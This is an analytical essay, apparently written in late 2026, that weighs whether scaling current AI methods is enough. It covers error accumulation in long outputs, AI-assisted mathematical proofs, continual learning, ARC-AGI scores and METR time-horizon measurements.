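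Majumdar next considers long outputs, assuming that each token has at least some fixed chance, ε, of being an unacceptable error, that errors add up, and that later text never undoes them. The chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is then at most e^(−εL). With an error rate of one in a thousand, that limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000.

A defender of scaling would reject the assumption that later text never corrects an error. A reasoning model can detect a wrong line and start again, and a programming agent can run its code and fix what fails. Majumdar shows that a checker slows the decline in quality, but models the checker as an oracle that restores the correct text, and few real tasks have such an oracle. The theorem also allows a better model to have a lower error rate ε. If scaling cuts ε by a factor of ten, the model can write ten times as much with the same chance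 of success.

The assumption that the model sees only the prompt is also easy to relax, as Majumdar's own theorem on added context shows. The ceiling applies to people too. An experienced clerk does better than the model in the example only because she has seen the file. A low ceiling does not mean that the output will be bad. A story may have thousands of good endings, and a model can write one of them without guessing the one a particular writer chose.

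Majumdar's ceiling is therefore a good reason to expect models to have trouble with work that depends on context nobody has written down, but it does not prevent discovery in mathematics. He observes that the best scores approach 100% on mathematics benchmarks while leveling off lower on writing benchmarks. This fits his theory, but developers have also trained their models much more heavily on mathematics than on writing.

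### The mathematics of 2026

A model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training data, because nobody has written one. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore the best available test of whether a large model can produce something new.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, according to an OpenAI announcement reproduced in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to this conjecture. People had posed the problem and made the conjecture.

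The matrix multiplication exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. With the schoolbook method, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen reduced this to 7 in 1969, and later work over several decades lowered it to a little under 5.2. According to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), an unnamed internal model at OpenAI found a method in October with an exponent of 9/4, which corresponds to about 4.8. Rafael Pass published an independent proof of this result, and in late October *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method for other researchers. In November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

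Both results contradicted expert opinion. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the lower bound refutes an old conjecture that multiplying two large tables of numbers takes hardly more work than writing them out. A system that blended the views in its training text would have favored square grids and an exponent of 2.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem in the summer. Claude failed to solve it but improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the line. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph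 Furman, examined the work.

On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that only a four-page note came with it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. In July, Fortune (2026) had quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Lean rejects steps that only sound plausible, which probably explains much of how this obstacle was overcome within four months.

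People contributed much more to this proof than to the other two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta's reporting that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have found it alone. He adds that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and has yielded no general lessons about how to do mathematics.

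Some of the year's results did not need expert guidance. Torres also reports that Quanta found most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, believes the papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians have yet to understand (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

In August, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that AI had solved nearly all of its famous problems by finding counterexamples. He also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. The October release looks a lot like that flood, and the Riemann result is a proof rather than a counterexample. His observations were reasonable at the time, but they no longer show a clear limit on what models can do in mathematics.

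Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not disclosed how the model produced the October results or how often it failed, and this objection still stands. The model is reliable at mathematics if it solved 377 of 400 problems, but if it solved 377 of 40,000, it succeeds about 1% of the time and depends on a checker to find the successes.

The proofs refute the claim that training data limit a model to results people already have, but they don't show that models invent fundamentally new methods. One number theorist told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The argument may turn out to be a very large rearrangement of known techniques. If so, rearrangement was enough to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, and a model that can only recombine known techniques could still be extremely capable.

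### A record without a new idea

Recombining known ideas can fall short in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of fractional solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one with rank at least 29 in 2024.

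In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI challenged AI to find a curve of rank 30, hoping that a solution would require a useful new idea. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the record in days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that people and AI have since searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three with rank at least 32.

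All of the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a particular geometric surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, found several other suitable surfaces, but nobody found a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected new records every week from some unpublished method, but none came.

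Quanta described the episode as showing AI's current limits. The episode does show that solving an open problem does not prove the solver had a new idea, since Epoch AI designed the challenge to require one and the solvers succeeded without one. But it is weak evidence of a limit specific to machines, because people have not found the missing method either. Quanta published the article on November 19, the day before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

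### Where no program can check the answer

Marcus and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof. They agree that testability made the proof possible and limits where the methods will work, but they disagree about how much important work can be tested. Marcus credits Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and doubts that the success will carry over to biology, business or robotics. He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself.

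An automatic checker can make an unreliable model reliable. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results and a model gets each one right half the time. If the proof checker Lean rejects the failures, the model needs about 2,000 attempts. Without a checker, its chance of getting all 1,000 right the first time is effectively zero. The same model could therefore prove a great theorem but be useless for a legal or business argument with as many steps, if nobody could tell which steps were wrong.

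But Lean can't choose the 1,000 intermediate results. Someone has to judge which ones would lead to the theorem long before the proof is complete, and a lawyer or a strategist needs similar judgment. The Riemann proof is encouraging evidence for other fields if Claude supplied most of that judgment, but much less encouraging if Alpöge did. OpenAI's single-prompt results are better evidence that a model can choose its own approach, though outsiders would need to know the failure rate and whether the model used Lean during the search to judge how good its choices were.

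Mathematics also has a part that no program checks. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis considers one of his own best theorems shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was finding them, and Lean would accept a clumsy choice as readily as a good one. According to Torres, Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. A model could start on that now. If it wrote an account that taught number theorists the proof's ideas well enough to use them elsewhere, it would have succeeded at work that Lean can't score.

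## Learning from few examples and learning on the job

Most paid work requires getting better at the job by doing it, but none of the mathematics of 2026 required a model to do this. People pick up lasting skills from a few weeks of ordinary experience. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so it starts each session with only what it learned before its release and whatever text it is given. Many critics consider this the decisive objection to scaling.

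The objection is that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than people do, and that they fall short at continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without the loss of earlier skills. In 2026 a model caught up with people at learning short, unfamiliar games, but there is no comparable result for a job that lasts months.

### Six months in the same job

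Suppose an insurance company splits work equally between a new claims handler and a model. The model's training already covers more insurance law than she will ever learn. Over the following months, she learns which garages pad their estimates, which brokers call everything urgent, and which letters her manager will send back. Nobody has written these things down, and some are true only of this office.

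Say she gets 20% of claims wrong at first and halves her error rate every two months, while the model gets 8% wrong throughout. She overtakes it during the third month. Over the half year they make about the same number of mistakes, but by the end her error rate is 2.5% and the model's is still 8%. Most benchmarks resemble a test given on her first day, when the model is far ahead.

If the handler in this office shows the model three padded estimates, it may well spot a fourth. This is in-context learning, which relies on the model's current input and doesn't change its weights. It can work from very few examples, but what the model learns lasts only as long as the input does. Training changes the weights, so the learning lasts, but it usually takes thousands of examples. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers,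 makes a rough guess that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans.

He also calculates how much a model stores per token in each of the two ways of learning. While Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, processes a text, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token. Its weights hold only 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, about 35 million times less. Training therefore has to compress the data heavily, and Patel thinks people benefit from a similar compression because it leaves them with intuitions instead of verbatim records.

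### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is an average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Under this definition, if one program reaches a given level of chess after ten games and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent. A program whose author built in opening theory counts as less intelligent than one that plays equally well without it. A high score on a familiar exam is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because the model may have needed enormous experience to achieve it.

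Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to limit the role of prior knowledge and experience. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organization that runs the tests. Larger pretrained models improved little, and models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly in March 2026. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, made the breakthrough in December 2024. It scored 75.7% within a budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with much more compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

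ARC-AGI-2 uses harder grid puzzles, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each one. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. A system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. The blogger ddxgz writes that the test was almost saturated by the time its successor appeared in March 2026.

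ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it by acting in the game. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so a program that eventually wins by trying everything scores badly. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The later scores below come from ddxgz, from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

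| Model | Reported | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. With the same harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

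Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of the model's trouble with the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The baseline was originally the second-best human player, and *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize changed it so that one unusually lucky run would no longer set the standard. The easier baseline may have lifted scores a little, but it can't explain a rise from under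 1%.

People are still cheaper. ARC Prize paid its players about $18 per completed game, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, or $139 per game even if it had covered all 135. But if prices fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues assume, even a twentyfold gap would close in a little over two years.

The action count covers only experience inside the game. Chollet's formula also penalizes a system for what it learned beforehand, and Astra had a vast amount of training, perhaps including practice on similar games. People also start with a lifetime of experience, so a fair comparison is hard. An employer wouldn't care about prior training as long as the model also learned quickly on the job, but office work has no fixed rules or clear end. ARC Prize stresses that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

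Chollet has changed his forecast in response. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still featured that remark in October 2026. But a month earlier, according to Pixel Magazine, Chollet had said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he had moved his forecast date for AGI earlier.

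### Keeping the experience as text

Unlike someone playing an ARC game, who can forget it as soon as it ends, the claims handler has to remember last month's claims. The simplest way to give a model this kind of memory is to keep everything in its context. The model then has an exact record and can reason about any part of it.

The difficulty is the size of the record. An employee who reads, hears and writes 10,000 words an hour takes in about 13 million tokens over 1,000 working hours, or roughly six months. Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes per token, so that record would fill about 4 terabytes, the memory of more than 50 H100 chips. Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so a record of everything on the employee's screen over the same period would need 320 terabytes. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer designs store much less per token, so the written record may soon be affordable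 for one valuable worker.

A model may also use a long record badly. Anthropic's Amodei told Patel that performance can degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. This could explain why Li and colleagues' agents lost accuracy as their histories grew.

Written notes are much smaller. The model or a colleague writes down what seems worth keeping, and a search program retrieves the relevant notes at the start of the next session. *When Memories Get Good* describes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as the default path if nobody finds a better way to update weights.

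*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much notes help a model whose weights are frozen. Mistral Large attempted 97 tasks four times each. Without memory, it succeeded in 6.4% of trials. Notes drawn from its own experience raised this to 10.3%, and notes from instruction raised it to 17.0%. It solved 13 tasks at least once without memory, 16 with notes from experience, and 32 with notes from instruction. Under all three conditions, it solved only 3.1% of the tasks in all four trials. This is probably because the design gives feedback after an attempt, so notes can't change a first trial that has already failed.

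Mistral Large did better still, at 28.9%, when it was given notes that a Claude Sonnet model had accumulated. The comparison with its own notes isn't quite fair, because it had Sonnet's finished notes from the first trial onward. Still, the result suggests that a weak model's notes are limited by its ability to identify and record useful information, which should improve with better models without any change to how memory works.

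Some skills are hard to write down. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each plays once, writes notes and hands them to the next. However long the line, no student will play well on the first try. The analogy is persuasive for physical skills but fits office work poorly. A model processing insurance claims is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes about an unfamiliar hall, because it already knows how to handle claims and needs only the details specific to the office. Notes should be enough to teach it a rule about a particular garage, though they will help less with a judgment that a claims handler can make but can't explain.

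Anthropic's products currently rely on text to learn on the job. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a feature called Dreaming. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, organized memory without duplicates or outdated entries. The old memory stays intact, and the model's weights do not change. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer credits the memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors. This is a testimonial on a sales page with no description of the comparison, so it is weak evidence of how the feature would do elsewhere.

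### Changing the weights

Companies also collect examples from many users and periodically fine-tune a shared model on them. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. It receives over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. This works because every user supplies evidence about the same question. The method can't teach the model what the staff of one insurance office know, because a single office produces too few examples and those from other offices would contradict them.

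Developers could instead update a separate copy of the weights for each customer while the model works, but they then run into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an earlier skill. A model with two weights, p and q, shows why. Its output for inputs a and b is p × a + q × b. Suppose it has learned p = q = 1, which correctly gives 2 for inputs of 1 and 1. It is then trained only on a new example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is zero, q has no effect on the error, so training changes only p, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of p = 3 and q = −1 would fit both examples, and training on the two together would find them.

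Mixing old examples with new ones is called rehearsal. *CLaaS* (2026) applies rehearsal to a deployed model by storing the model's experience and training on it again. Developers can also limit forgetting by training a small add-on to the weights instead of all the weights. Scale alone may not help, since *CLaaS* cites a 2025 finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested a very modest version of the handler's task, with fewer facts than a new employee learns in a morning. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and checked whether the models could still use the earlier ones. The models learned to use a fact in new questions better from varied examples than from repetition. When a model stopped using an earlier fact, it sometimes still assigned the correct statement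 a raised probability. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve the fact, which is probably easier to fix.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. Without any training, the model diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights behind them, and its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose by 6.6 points. Over eight consecutive sessions, its accuracy only went up. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing, restoring over 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. In one model family, only the largest model succeeded, while the smaller ones made no edits or broke themselves.

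That pattern is encouraging for scaling, because the ability appeared as models got larger. But Liu's model had graded answers to learn from, whereas an insurance office may not discover for a year that someone misjudged a claim. A gain of 6.6 points on one kind of problem is also much less than the judgment a person builds up over six months.

Even a perfect update method would leave some problems. A company has to test and approve a model before relying on it, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing that approval. Serving private weights is also expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips fully only when writing more than 2,400 texts at once. A large company could generate that much work for its own version, but one person with fully personal weights might pay over a hundred times more per answer. Small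 add-ons would avoid most of this expense, because customers could share the main weights.

### Four critics and their remedies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that companies pay for practice environments to teach models specific skills, such as using Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that if they can't, AGI is not close. He describes a biologist whose work includes judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so nobody can build a training program for each.

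His dilemma leaves out the possibility, which he later takes seriously, that a model becomes a good learner by practicing in many environments. He also concedes that teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it. But these objections don't refute the macrophage story. Its point is that the economy has so many small, local skills that only quick learning can deal with them.

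Patel's preferred remedy is self-distillation. With a whole week of office work in its context, a model can treat a particular broker's claims appropriately. The developer then trains the weights so that the model makes the same predictions without that context. Every token provides a training signal, and no program has to score the result. More speculatively, the model could also build simulations of its job and practice in them at length. In December 2025 he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, though he has since sketched how an early version might work by the end of 2027.

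Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever gave a broader diagnosis, saying that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters only that. He wants to build a system that learns as well as a bright teenager and then send it out to learn each job. He said he had ideas about the principle behind such learning but would not describe them, so outsiders can't evaluate his remedy.

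Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the field went wrong earlier, by separating learning from use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and his former student argue that no amount of preparation can be enough, because the world is far more complex than any mind, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton also calls synthetic data a big mistake, because a program that simulates the world is always far smaller than the world.

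Sutton proposes the most specific remedy, which has two parts. First, each weight would get its own learning rate, which the system would learn. Most weights would barely move when a new example arrives, and this would protect old skills. The second part, continual backprop, addresses networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new. In an experiment Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, a network learned a long series of image-sorting tasks with standard training. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly replacing little-used units with new random ones.

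Javed says developers couldn't add these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try this. Nobody has shown that the cure works in a network the size of a frontier model, so Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" is a prediction. Sutton also says no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Astra seems to be a counterexample, at least in small games. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own notation and used them to plan its moves.

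Yann LeCun attributes the problem to the training data. He has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. By this count, children are not especially sample-efficient, but their data is richer, and they learn from it how objects behave before anyone explains it to them. LeCun proposes training systems to predict abstract representations of what they observe and to plan with the resulting world model. He has also worked on making lasting changes to a model after training. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system he helped develop that adjusts its world model during planning when, for example, an object weighs less than expected.

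### The reply that context is enough

OpenAI's Pachocki is the most prominent advocate of in-context learning. In an interview summarized in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, he rejects the idea that the field has neglected continual learning and says it is "really the thing that we're building". He wants to build on GPT-3's approach, in which a model learns during pretraining how to learn from its context. He considers this more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to keep improving. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert similarly calls Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and says better context management can solve it.

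Supporters of this view accept that training is inefficient. But training happens only once, so a model that needed a million times more data than a person can still be worthwhile if it learns quickly once deployed. Their best evidence is Astra, which learned the ARC games without any change to its weights.

A commenter on Patel's December essay adds that it may be better to compare a person with a company's worth of copies of a model. If models need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies can still collect that data sooner than the person would, and other copies can build the practice environments. The commenter concedes that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can run a thousand wars in parallel. Patel makes the same point about starting a business or winning an election.

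The case for relying on context alone is strong for work that takes hours or days and for local knowledge that somebody can put into words, but it is unproven for skills that build up over months. Notes also add token costs to every session because the model must reread them, whereas knowledge in the weights adds nothing to the cost of an answer. A direct test would put two copies of the same agent in the same real job for six months, one with only notes and the other with weight updates, and compare their monthly errors with a new employee's. The experiment with Mistral Large was far shorter, with only four trials per task.

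Anthropic's researchers have been optimistic that models can learn by updating their weights as well as through context. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. Dreaming and similar products make agents more useful from one session to the next, but they don't give a model the lasting skill that Patel has in mind.

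### Whether continual learning would count as scaling

Scaling "current approaches" in the narrow sense won't be enough for learning on the job. A larger transformer trained on more data may learn better from its context, but extra pretraining can't make its weights change after release.

In the wide sense, the answer depends on the remedy. Long contexts and notes are already part of current approaches. Self-distillation would also count as one, since a developer could apply it to an existing transformer with the kind of training companies use today. It would change when training happens and where the data come from. Sutton's learning rule and LeCun's world models would be new approaches, because each replaces the way the system learns and requires a new model. Sutskever's undisclosed principle probably belongs with them, because he presents it as a matter for research rather than more scaling.

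Self-distillation could also matter sooner. If it works, every leading company could add it to its best model within months. Sutton's method would first have to produce a new model that catches up with the existing ones, which developers have spent years and many billions of dollars improving.

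## Long tasks and reliability

An AI that learns nothing on the job could still take over a lot of work if it could finish long assignments alone and get them right nearly every time. The best models could finish software tasks of about 4 minutes in early 2023 and about a working week in late 2026, but only in half of their attempts. That success rate is too low for work such as accounting.

### How METR measures a time horizon

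An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization estimates it.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

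An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the results. Staff review suspicious successes in case the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of success against task length:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures make k about 0.8, so on this curve GPT-5 has a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

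The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents usually finish several times faster. METR wants tasks that can't be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, so a model wouldn't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving a thousand one-hour problems. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and someone who knew the code could do faster.

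### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at roughly 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reports from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of the tasks they can finish keeps doubling about every 110 days.

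Kinniment and colleagues also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had been running out of difficult tasks all year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added a notice that results above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

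Harder tasks are expensive to make. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of expert work, and some of the three might fail. Cotra notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Open-ended tasks also require paying people to judge the results.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might also affect the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons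 have grown faster than reported.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks.

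The longest task the agent can do with a success rate of P is h × log₂(1/P), where h is the length of task it completes half the time. If h is 16 hours, or two days' work, the longest task would be about 5 hours (16 × 0.322) at 80% success and about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours) at 99%.

To complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. That is 69 times 16 hours, an increase that would take 22 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. If Ord's model is right and the growth continues, unreliability delays automation by a couple of years but does not prevent it.

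The model's predictions for 80% horizons are too high. The table compares them with early published estimates for three models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 min | 1 min 17 s | 37 s |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

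METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, before Cotra gave her figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours.

Ord's model fails partly because tasks of the same length are not equally difficult. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its chance of completing a randomly chosen task four times in a row is about 35%, compared with 6% if it had a 50% chance on every task. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 65%, compared with 94%. GPT-5 is therefore more consistent than Ord's model implies, but it gains less from trying again.

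Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 98% of the 2-minute tasks and 71% of the 30-minute tasks.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If a bug made one task in a hundred impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%. Estimates of the 99% horizon also depend heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. A 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes under Ord's model, but only about three and a half minutes on a curve as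 shallow as GPT-5's.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In Ord's model, every mistake that matters is final, much as it is in Majumdar's limit on long outputs. People finish years-long projects because they find and fix most of their mistakes. An agent can do the same, and small improvements in this skill can lengthen its horizon enormously.

Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate and repairs a fraction c of them before they do lasting damage. Its horizon becomes

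h = h₀/(1 − c)

where h₀ is its horizon if it repairs nothing. With h₀ at 16 hours, an agent that repairs 10% of its mistakes has a horizon of just under 18 hours. At 80% the horizon is 80 hours, at 90% it is 160, and at 99% it is 1,600. The agent makes as many mistakes as before in every case.

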